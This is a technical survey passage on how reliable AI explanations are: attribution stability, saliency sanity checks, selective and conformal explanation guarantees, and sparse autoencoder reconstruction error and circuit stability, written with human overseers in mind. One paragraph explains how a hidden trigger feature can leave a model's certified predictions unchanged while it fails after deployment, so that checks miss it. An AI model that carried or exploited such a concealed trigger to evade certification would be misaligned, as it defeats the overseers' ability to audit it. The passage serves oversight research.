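The gain in stability isn't evidence of better explanations, either. Jin and colleagues measured it on random selections of features, and smoothing made even those more stable because it made the classifier less sensitive to whichever features appeared next.

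### Stable explanations with no information

A stable explanation can still be uninformative. Sengupta and colleagues tested an explainer that returns the same map for every input. It scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but a simple model that used its top features had an R² (the share of variation explained) of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored only 0.21 for stability, but a simple model that used its top features had an R² of 0.87.

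Other stability scores have the same weakness. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, count how many of the top features keep clearly separate attributions over repeated runs. They prove that a perfectly faithful explainer would reach the maximum score as its noise vanished, but an explainer that always returned the attributions 3, 2 and 1 would reach it too. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects the whole input is trivially stable in the added-feature sense. Larger selections generally have an advantage, so stability rates are comparable only between selections of similar size.

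Real explainers can come close to the constant map. The edge-highlighting maps described earlier come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which randomised a network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the network had lost everything it had learned.

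In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation is the same for such a network and one trained on the correct labels, it can't show how the latter connects images to labels.

Visual inspection is a poor way to judge these tests. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, because the method multiplies by the input, which contains that outline. The signs of the attributions had become random much earlier.

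Later work disputes how much failing a sanity check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) likewise argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Guided backpropagation is therefore not literally a constant explainer, and its failure in the original test may be partly due to the task.

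Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. An overseer can still use the test on a single explanation by explaining the same input on several randomised copies of the model. If the results closely resemble the original explanation, the overseer has little reason to believe that the original reflects what the model learned.

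### Explanations that ought to change

A correct explanation can be very unstable. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first number affects the output, and at (1, 1.01) it is (0, 1). Both explanations are correct. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the explanations are 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the two points approach the boundary where the numbers are equal. Dividing by the change in output wouldn't account for the jump, because the output is 1.01 both times. A measure that uses the model's internal activations might account for it, if different units were active at the two points.

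Stability is therefore not necessary for an explanation to be faithful. Sengupta and colleagues call it necessary for a useful explanation, but in their own results the explainer with a score of 0.21 was by far the more useful of the two.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, an explanation's purpose determines whether it should follow an abrupt change in the model. A developer tracing an output back to its causes needs to see everything that influenced it, including background noise that matters only for a single image. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. An overseer investigating one strange decision is usually in the developer's position, and a smoothed explanation could hide the quirk they are looking for.

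*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic about stability, arguing that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones because, without robustness, several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. This is reasonable where the model itself behaves steadily, since a stability test then removes explanations that depend on incidental details of the method, though it can't remove an explanation that is stable but wrong. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which extends stability guarantees to circuits, warns that users could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model.

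### What instability shows

When a small change to the input alters an explanation, the explainer is in error only if the model works the same way at both inputs and the difference exceeds the sampling noise. An overseer can measure the noise by rerunning the explainer, and can check whether the model works the same way by changing each feature slightly around both inputs and recording the response. For example, the linear model f = 3a + b responds three times as strongly to a as to b everywhere. If an explainer meant to measure those responses ranks a first at one input and b first at its neighbour, and reruns don't change either ranking, the second explanation is wrong.

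If the model's response really changes between the two inputs, a lender could still give the explanation as the reason for one refusal. But the lender would be wrong to tell a similar applicant to expect the same reason, or to assume when advising the first applicant that the model will respond the same way after their record changes.

A low stability rate for added features shows that the unselected features can overturn the prediction that the selected ones produce, so the selection isn't a sufficient reason for the prediction. The selected features may still have mattered a great deal. As with deletion tests, the rate could also be low because partly hidden inputs look unnatural, and Jin and colleagues note that their rate depends on how they hide features and on the cutoff they use to select them. If the prediction keeps changing with several kinds of filler for the hidden features, the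 overseer has better grounds for blaming the explanation.

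## Thresholds, guarantees and refusing to explain

A system can use a reliability score to automatically withhold an explanation that scores too low or compute a better one. Someone has to choose the cutoff, and conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for that choice. But the guarantee holds only on average over many inputs, so it may fail for the kind of input an overseer is examining.

### A fast explainer with a slower one in reserve

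An amortized explainer is a network that learns to predict attributions in one step. It avoids the many model runs that Shapley values need, but it can be badly wrong on individual inputs. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) give the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a language model classified as negative. A careful calculation attributed the classification to the words "not amazing", but the amortized explainer highlighted "Better than" instead.

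Their system tries to detect such failures. They train the amortized explainer on noisy Shapley estimates, each based on 12 random orderings of the features, and test two uncertainty scores:

- Deep uncertainty comes from training the explainer 20 times with different random seeds. The score is the variance of the 20 attributions for each feature, averaged over the features.
- Learned uncertainty comes from a second network, which predicts the squared difference between the amortized explanation and a noisy Shapley estimate for the same input.

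All 20 explainers describe the same target model, so their disagreement is evidence of error in the explainer, whereas disagreement between several target models would not be. The explainers could still share a bias.

Learned uncertainty has a different weakness in that it can make a more accurate explanation look less reliable. If the errors of the two explanations are uncorrelated, their average squared difference equals the amortized explainer's squared error plus the sampling variance. An input with a squared error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.05 then scores 0.06, which is worse than the 0.05 scored by an input with four times the squared error (0.04) but a variance of only 0.01.

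The scores worked well in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the amortized explanations with Shapley values computed from many more model runs, using 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets. The table gives the mean squared error when the system keeps only the least uncertain half of the explanations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | All inputs | Accepted half | Rejected half |
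|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News (article popularity) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the rejected explanations had about eight times the error of the accepted ones, but on News only 1.6 times. For the two language models, ranking the explanations by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as ranking them by their true errors.

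### Reusing the first guess

For a rejected input, the system computes a fresh Shapley estimate from random samples. It doesn't discard the amortized explanation, but blends the two:

λ · amortized + (1 − λ) · sampled.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues blend an amortized explanation with a sampled one, giving the amortized one weight λ. They sort held-out inputs into bands of similar uncertainty and choose the λ for each band that brings the blend closest to another Shapley estimate. If the two explanations have uncorrelated errors, with mean squares a (amortized) and m (sampled), the best λ is m/(a + m) and the blend's mean squared error is am/(a + m). With a = 0.1 and m = 0.2, λ is ⅔ and the blend's error is 0.067, which is lower than either explanation's error even though the sampled one's is twice the amortized one's.

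On two of the four datasets tested, the sampled estimates were worse on average than the amortized explanations, so replacing the rejected explanations with them increased the error. Blending reduced the error, and the largest errors also shrank. After the system blended the most uncertain 20% of Yelp explanations, the worst 4% ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10% had before.

Twelve orderings of a 100-word text take 1,201 runs of the target model, so blending only 30% of the texts cuts the average to about 360 runs per text. But the system can correct only the gap between a fast estimate and the full Shapley calculation.

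### Refusing to give an answer

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose withholding the prediction along with a poor explanation and passing the case to a person. Their system has a predictor f, an explainer e and a rejector. The rejector computes a quality score φ and compares it with a threshold τ. For an input x, the system

- abstains if φ(x, f, e) < τ, and
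- otherwise returns the prediction f(x) and its explanation e(f, x).

Older systems abstain when the prediction is uncertain or the input is unfamiliar. Neither rule catches a model that makes a confident, correct prediction from an irrelevant feature.

The rejector, called REX, learns from labelled explanations. In the main tests, an explanation counts as high quality only if it passes three checks:

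- Faithfulness: the prediction should change little when the researchers alter features with zero attribution, and a lot when they alter the others. The least faithful 10% of explanations fail.
- Stability: ten runs of the explainer on the same input should give similar attributions. The least stable 10% fail.
- Plausibility: the explanation should agree with more than half of a list of features that ought, or ought not, to matter. The lists come from clinical guidelines, fairness rules and known spurious correlations.

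REX is a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Its inputs are the attributions and the measured faithfulness and stability. People can also flag individual attributions as wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples by adding noise to the flagged attributions in good explanations and to the unflagged ones in bad explanations, assuming that neither change affects overall quality. The gain in AUROC was small, about 2% on average.

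Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold τ so that the system rejects either as many cases as people have time to handle or the same share of cases as were low quality in the training data.

They compared REX with four other scores: the novelty of the input, the confidence of the prediction, the novelty of the explanation, and PASTA, a learned model of human preferences. The target model was a linear classifier, and Kernel SHAP produced the explanations. The last column shows REX's AUROC when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged plausibility instead of the fixed lists.

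| Dataset | REX | Best other score | REX with language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Sleep stages | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Adult (income) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

On the sleep data, prediction confidence had an AUROC of only 0.24, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A rejector that used only stability scored 0.57, and one that used only faithfulness scored 0.67. A rejector trained only on plausibility reached 0.76, almost as high as REX.

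The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels can be computed from REX's inputs. The faithfulness and stability labels come from applying cutoffs to two of those inputs, and the plausibility label depends only on which attributions are zero. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore shows that REX can learn a simple rule from a few hundred examples. The much lower scores on Adult and COMPAS with language-model labels fit this reading.

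### What labels from people teach

Stradiotti and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a football shot would score, explained its predictions for 1,050 shots, and had five football fans rate each explanation. REX reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for PASTA, 0.49 for explanation novelty, 0.46 for confidence and 0.39 for input novelty. They had already removed the explanations on which raters disagreed most, leaving 718, so REX might do worse on the full set.

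These labels measure plausibility. The raters saw the players' positions, the predicted probability and the explanation, but not the model's computation. They judged whether the explanation was "consistent with how you would explain the predicted probability of scoring". A rejector trained on their answers therefore learns which explanations football fans would give.

Plausibility alone also accounts for most of the simulated low-quality labels on some datasets. The faithfulness and stability checks each fail 10% of explanations, so together they fail at most 20%. On the sleep data, 60% of explanations were low quality, so at least two-thirds of those failed on plausibility alone. On COMPAS, more than half did.

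The COMPAS labels show how this could mislead an auditor. Race and sex are listed as features that should not matter, and an explanation passes only if it gives both an attribution of zero. If the target model uses race, a faithful explanation fails and a false one that omits race can pass. An institution might be glad to withhold such predictions, but an auditor would have to read the rejected explanations to find out that the model uses race, because none of the accepted ones would show it.

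Even the faithfulness label depends on the chosen test, as Shanklin and colleagues would predict. REX combines its two measurements with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. In the earlier example of a review containing both "superb" and "wonderful", the explanation "superb" would score zero because the word is fully sufficient for the prediction but not at all necessary. To teach a rejector about faithfulness, developers would need labels based on the model's behaviour, such as results from several deletion tests or planted answers.

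### Conformal prediction step by step

Both systems set their thresholds by the share of cases to accept or reject. Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable error rate instead. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a lender has a quickly computed estimate of one feature's Shapley value and wants a range that contains the exact value 80% of the time.

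1. Choose a score that measures how far off an estimate is. Here it is the absolute difference between the cheap estimate and the exact value.
2. Compute the score on a held-out calibration set that played no part in building the explainer. For nine past applicants, suppose the errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.14.
3. Find the quantile. For n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, it is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Here k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the quantile is 0.09.
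4. For a new applicant, include every value whose score would be at most 0.09. If the cheap estimate is 0.30, the range is 0.21 to 0.39.

The method works because the new applicant's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8/10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This requires the ten cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one population. The method assumes nothing else about the data or the explainer, and a poor explainer only makes the range wider.

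For 90% coverage, the quantile is the ninth smallest error, 0.14. For 95%, it would be the tenth smallest, but there are only nine errors, so the range is infinite. A finite range at 95% requires at least 19 calibration cases.

The same calculation can set a threshold for refusing to explain. Suppose an evaluator has reliability scores for 19 explanations known to be wrong, and accepts a new explanation only if it scores above the 18th lowest of those scores. A new wrong explanation then has at most a 2/20, or 10%, chance of passing. This does not limit the share of accepted explanations that are wrong, which also depends on how often the explainer is right.

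### Image regions with a guarantee

Calibration usually needs true explanations, which nobody has for photographs. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, calibrate against the classifier's own output instead. For each calibration image, they find the highest attribution cutoff that preserves the original class when only the pixels above it are kept and the rest are set to a baseline value. They then choose one shared cutoff for new images, at or below the individual cutoffs of about 95% of the calibration images. The explanation of a new image is the region above the shared cutoff. Another version selects superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

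The table gives their results for FastSHAP, an amortized explainer, at a target of 95%.

| Dataset | Superpixels: share of image kept | Superpixels: class preserved | Pixels: share of image kept | Pixels: class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 24% | 93.0% | 30% | 86.9% |
| Dogs and cats | 36% | 94.9% | 19% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 96.0% | 37% | 84.8% |
| Flowers | 95% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
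| Pets | 57% | 90.5% | 82% | 87.6% |

Eight of the ten results are below 95%. With calibration and test sets of this size, chance would explain a gap of about one or two percentage points, but not ten.

The likely reason is that the proof guarantees less than it appears to. With a probability of about 95%, the new image's own cutoff is at or above the shared one, so the region contains a set of pixels that would be enough by themselves. But the region can also contain extra pixels that change the class, as one extra patch changed "goldfish" to "axolotl" in the earlier example.

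A region can also preserve the class but be uninformative because it covers most of the image. The regions from Kernel SHAP covered more than 90% of the image on average in every dataset. Alkhatib and Lowry treat smaller regions as more informative, and expect an explainer that assigned importance at random to need nearly the whole image to preserve the class.

For a single image, an overseer can skip the guarantee and run the classifier on the region alone, which takes one query and shows whether the predicted class stays the same. Neither the guarantee nor the query establishes that the classifier relied on that region when classifying the full image.

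### Sets of concepts

A self-explaining network makes its prediction from human-readable concepts. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a type called a concept bottleneck model, which scores the concepts in an image and then predicts a label from those scores. In one task, the labels are 20 broad categories such as "people", and the concepts are 100 narrower ones such as "boy", "girl" and "man".

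The conformal score measures the distance between the network's concept scores and the correct answers, written as ones and zeros. Suppose the network gives a photograph 0.7 for "boy", 0.2 for "girl" and 0.1 for "man". If all concepts have equal weight, the score for "boy" is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The score for "girl" is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.6, and for "man" it is 1.8. With a quantile of 1.0, the set contains only "boy", while a quantile of 1.7 adds "girl". A larger set means more uncertainty about the concepts.

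With a permitted error rate of 5%, the sets missed the true concept for 4.4% of the photographs and 4.7% of the images of handwritten digits. A simpler method, which added concepts until their raw probabilities passed a threshold, missed it for 7.3% of the photographs.

The "true" concept is the dataset's label for the photograph. If the network mistakes a boy for a girl and then correctly predicts "people", the faithful explanation is "girl", because that concept drove the prediction, but the coverage calculation counts a set containing only "girl" as an error. High coverage shows that the network usually recognises what is in the image, but it doesn't show whether the explanation matches the network's computation.

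Guarantees about the target model's predictions reveal even less. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature. The feature is zero for every input used in certification, so the models have identical predictions, accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on those inputs. If the feature becomes active after deployment, as a hidden trigger might, one model fails. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internals. Querying the models with the feature active would also distinguish them, but the tester would need to know which feature to try.

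### Average coverage and rare groups

Conformal prediction normally guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs like those in the calibration set. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose 95% ranges for a drug's effect are correct for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. The average still reaches 95% because the ranges are correct for more than 95% of older patients.

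Like average accuracy, overall coverage for explanations can hide poor results on rare inputs. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to a rare group, and the ranges cover the true value for 50% of that group and 94.4% of the other inputs. Overall coverage is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4%, or about 90%, the promised level.

An average within a single explanation can mislead similarly. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME fitted the whole neighbourhood of an input better than a rival method. But LIME was less accurate on the part of the neighbourhood that matched the features in its explanation, which is the part users take the explanation to describe.

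An overseer would prefer conditional coverage, which holds for each particular input. Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges with infinite expected length at almost every input. A finite sample almost never contains the exact input in question, so it can't rule out that the true value there differs sharply from the values at nearby inputs.

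Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could cover every group above a certain size. The obvious way is to raise the overall coverage level. If at most 0.5% of all ranges miss, the error rate in a group that makes up 10% of inputs is at most 5%, even if every error falls in that group. So 99.5% ranges give at least 95% coverage in every group of that size or larger, but they may be extremely wide and need at least 199 calibration cases to be finite. For groups as small as 1%, the level rises to 99.95% and the minimum to 1,999 cases. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method that has to protect every possible group of a given size can do substantially better than this.

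### Choosing the groups in advance

Guarantees are more practical for groups named beforehand. The simplest method computes a separate quantile for each group. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that when groups are defined by their true label, a group with too few calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction sets include every possible answer. At 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine calibration cases to avoid this.

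Even nine cases give a fragile guarantee, because the 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. The threshold is then the largest of the nine errors, and for one calibration set in ten it covers less than 77% of the group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease. Separate calibration fell short of the target for 71% of high-risk subgroups. In one rare subgroup, the range shrank to a fifth of the reference width and missed the true values.

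Sharing data between groups can help. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) cluster classes with similar score distributions and compute one threshold per cluster. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this typically gave better coverage within classes than existing methods. The method relies on the clustered classes having similar score distributions, which is hardest to check for the classes with the fewest examples.

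*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a more general method. The user specifies groups, or ways the mix of inputs might change, and the method fits a threshold that varies with the input so that coverage holds for all of them. In the Alzheimer's study, it restored coverage in the subgroups but needed ranges 1.68 times the reference width for rare clinical subgroups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups and shows that the error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, which is the best rate any method can achieve. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases.

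A user also needs enough test cases to check the result, as *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) states. If a group's true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured on 20 test cases has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

### Cases chosen because they are unusual

Selecting a case because it is strange breaks exchangeability, so even the average guarantee no longer applies. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show this in *CONFEX* with counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would get it approved. They searched for the nearest input whose conformal set contained only the desired outcome. With an ordinary conformal threshold, the search found a point far from any real data. The set looked certain there, but the calibration cases provided no evidence about such inputs.

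Their repair calculates the quantile from calibration cases near the candidate input, and counts the candidate as one more case with equal weight and an infinite score. If only four calibration cases are nearby, the candidate has one-fifth of the weight, so a set with 90% coverage must include every outcome. This is correct, because there is too little evidence to exclude any. With nine or more neighbours, the set can be smaller. The guarantee is still an average, but over a neighbourhood rather than the whole population, and the user has to decide which inputs count as near.

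An overseer could calibrate explanations in the same way if they had labelled explanations for similar cases. For a rare behaviour there may be none, and the method would then not rule out any possibilities.

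## Reconstruction error and stability in sparse autoencoders and circuits

Even without labelled explanations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a warning, because anyone can compare the activation it rebuilds with the original.

### The part an autoencoder fails to rebuild

An SAE's encoder scores thousands of features by how strongly each seems to be present in an activation x. The common TopK design keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving features:

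x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its score, and b is close to the average activation μ. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measure the unexplained variance of a single activation as

u(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖².

If x differs from the average by (3, 4) and the SAE rebuilds the difference as (3, 2), then u(x) is 4/25, or 16%. A value above 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is farther from x than the average is.

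The missing 16% does not appear in the list of active features, but the target model uses the whole activation. A high u(x) therefore indicates that the list is incomplete, but it does not show whether the missing part affected the output. A direct test is to replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced an activation at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction and checked whether the model's next word changed. For a logic puzzle about a violinist, the next word was "silent" with both the original and the reconstruction. For a similar puzzle about an enzyme, the original led to "insol", the start of "insoluble", but the reconstruction led to "a". The layer's active features are therefore not enough to account for the enzyme answer. An overseer can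 apply this test to any single input with one extra run of the model.

### A certificate for the average

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also make the swap on many texts and use the results to bound the original model's average loss, in bits per token. With N held-out texts, the bound is

R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + a sampling margin.

- R̂ is the average loss with rebuilt activations, using only features that were active in a separate calibration set.
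- ε̂ is the average change in loss that the SAE's rebuilding causes, ignoring its sign.
- η̂ is the share of texts that need a feature missing from the calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses.
- The margin allows for the limited sample and shrinks with the square root of N.

The bound assumes that the texts are independent draws from the population of interest. It also needs a loss that can't become infinite, so the calculation mixes the model's predictions with a uniform guess.

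For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 texts, the bound is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919 bits. The SAE passes if the bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits.

This standard is lenient, since the original model's loss is only 5.29 bits, and passing it mainly rules out a complete breakdown. With 450,000 texts, layer 20 passed even a stricter version of the bound, although the original and rebuilt activations led to the same top prediction only 36% of the time. At layer 30, they agreed 67% of the time.

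Failing is more informative than passing. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of data, and at layer 4 the top predictions agreed less than 1% of the time. This was partly because later layers amplified the errors made at early ones. The same unexplained variance can therefore do more damage at one layer than at another, and a threshold chosen for layer 30 may be too loose for layer 4. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

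The certificate concerns an average over a population of texts. The enzyme puzzle could fail under an SAE that passes easily.

### Skipping inputs with high reconstruction error

Chatzoudis and colleagues use u(x) to decide, image by image, whether to act on an SAE's features. Their target model is CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text labels. They try to improve its accuracy by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change what the model does. Here the vector amplifies the image's own active features, and the steered activation, before rescaling to its original length, is

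x + α(x − b) + α(x̂ − x),

where α sets the strength. The middle term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from the average. The last term is the SAE's error, and its length is √u(x) times the activation's distance from the average, multiplied by α. At u(x) = 0.16, the error is 40% as long as the useful term. At 1.93, the average for a set of bird photographs, it is about 39% longer than the useful term.

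They therefore skip steering when u(x) exceeds a threshold, which they set from unlabelled training images. The table shows CLIP's accuracy with the threshold at the 99th percentile and one SAE trained on CIFAR-100, the bird dataset and a third dataset.

| Dataset | Never steered | Always steered | Steered only below the threshold | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
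| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 23% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The rule prevented large losses on birds, aircraft and scenes by rejecting nearly every image in those datasets. This is good evidence that u(x) detects unfamiliar kinds of image, but weaker evidence that it can separate good cases from bad ones within a dataset.

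EuroSAT can test that because a stricter threshold splits it roughly in half. Steering only the 54% of images with the lowest error reduced accuracy from 31.6% to 30.4%, and steering the rest as well raised it to 30.8%, so the harm came from the images that the SAE reconstructed best.

One set of reported figures is also inconsistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, the loosest threshold left 0.66% of images unsteered, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than with steering on every image. Leaving 0.66% of images unsteered can't change accuracy by more than 0.66 points, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups.

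An SAE's active features can also help identify inputs for which its feature labels may be less reliable. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare an image's active features with the average for the class the model predicts. With a Vision Transformer, low similarity separated unfamiliar kinds of image from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.92. They also asked GPT-5.5 whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image, and found that they fitted unfamiliar images less often. This matters because an SAE could rebuild an activation accurately from features whose usual labels don't apply to that input.

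### Large activations that hide content error

Language models often have a few very large activation components at a few positions, such as the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these components put 70–99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. Their SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so the overall score looked good no matter how poorly they reconstructed everything else (the "content", in Delisle and Tan's terms).

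Suppose an activation's total variance is 100 units, of which the dominant direction holds 90 and the content holds 10. If the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction perfectly and misses 2 units of content, the unexplained variance is 2% overall but 20% for the content. In general, if the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and has no error, then

content error = total error / (1 − w).

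The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the content unexplained, which is about 890 times the unexplained share of the variance.

The problem varies widely among publicly released SAEs. The median ratio of content error to total error was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 for Qwen Scope. Removing about the largest 0.8% of activations lowered Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03. Qwen Scope's developers also removed extreme activations during training, so the unfiltered ratio makes its SAEs look much worse than they are.

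These are averages over a dataset, but the same arithmetic applies to a single activation if w is the dominant direction's share of that activation's squared distance from the average. An overseer who applies a threshold to u(x) could therefore accept an activation with massive components and reject an ordinary one with the same content error. The overseer can avoid this by leaving the dominant direction out of both the numerator and the denominator.

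Delisle and Tan go further and remove the direction before training the SAE, then add it back to the output. This reduced content error by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

Massive activations also make some features look more important than they are. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An SAE can build one strong direction from many combinations of features, and the combination it learns varies between training runs. An explanation of GPT-2's behaviour based on those top features would therefore mostly describe features specific to one training run. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, 73% to 99.5% of the top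 features recurred between runs in the affected models.

### Features close to the selection cutoff

Individual active features can be unreliable even when the content error is low. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts on which a feature was active and checked whether it stayed active. In GPT-2, common features nearly always did, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, often did not.

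The main cause was k, the number of features the SAE may use. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the average survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%. It also reduced the reconstruction error of the largest SAE from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer choosing k by reconstruction error alone would pick the SAE with less dependable rare features.

A TopK SAE drops any feature whose activation is not among the k highest, however small the gap. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th when k was 128, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it fell to 155th and was dropped. Such a feature can still have a convincing label, because the label usually comes from the texts that activate it most, where it is likely to be far above the cutoff.

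A feature's distance above the cutoff, called the active margin, is a reliability score for that feature on one input, and it can be computed without labels or paraphrases. When the input was paraphrased, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The margin predicted which features would become inactive with an AUROC of 0.73 at the main layer tested and 0.75 to 0.85 at six others.

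Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features track wording rather than meaning, so they should vanish when the wording changes. They also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas an overseer usually reads features at a single word. Their averages exclude features active on less than 0.5% of activations, which might include the ones that matter in a search for rare misbehaviour.

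Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to keep a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of GPT-2's rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The training made no clear difference for Gemma-2-9B.

### Why circuits vary

To find a circuit, researchers measure how much each connection in the network contributes to a behaviour. They run the model on a prompt, replace the value passing along one connection with its value from an altered prompt, and record how the output changes. They then average the effects over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest averages.

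The effect of a connection can be calculated exactly for one prompt and one altered version of it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this in GPT-2 Small and found that the effects varied a lot between prompts. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, so a connection with an average effect of 1.0 would typically have an effect between about 0.5 and 1.5 on a particular prompt. A connection can matter more for one input than another, so this variation isn't error. Most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients, which does add error. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

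Méloux and colleagues then studied how the variation affects the finished circuit. They resampled each dataset 100 times and found a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three language tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. When the prompts were paraphrased instead, the overlap was about 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

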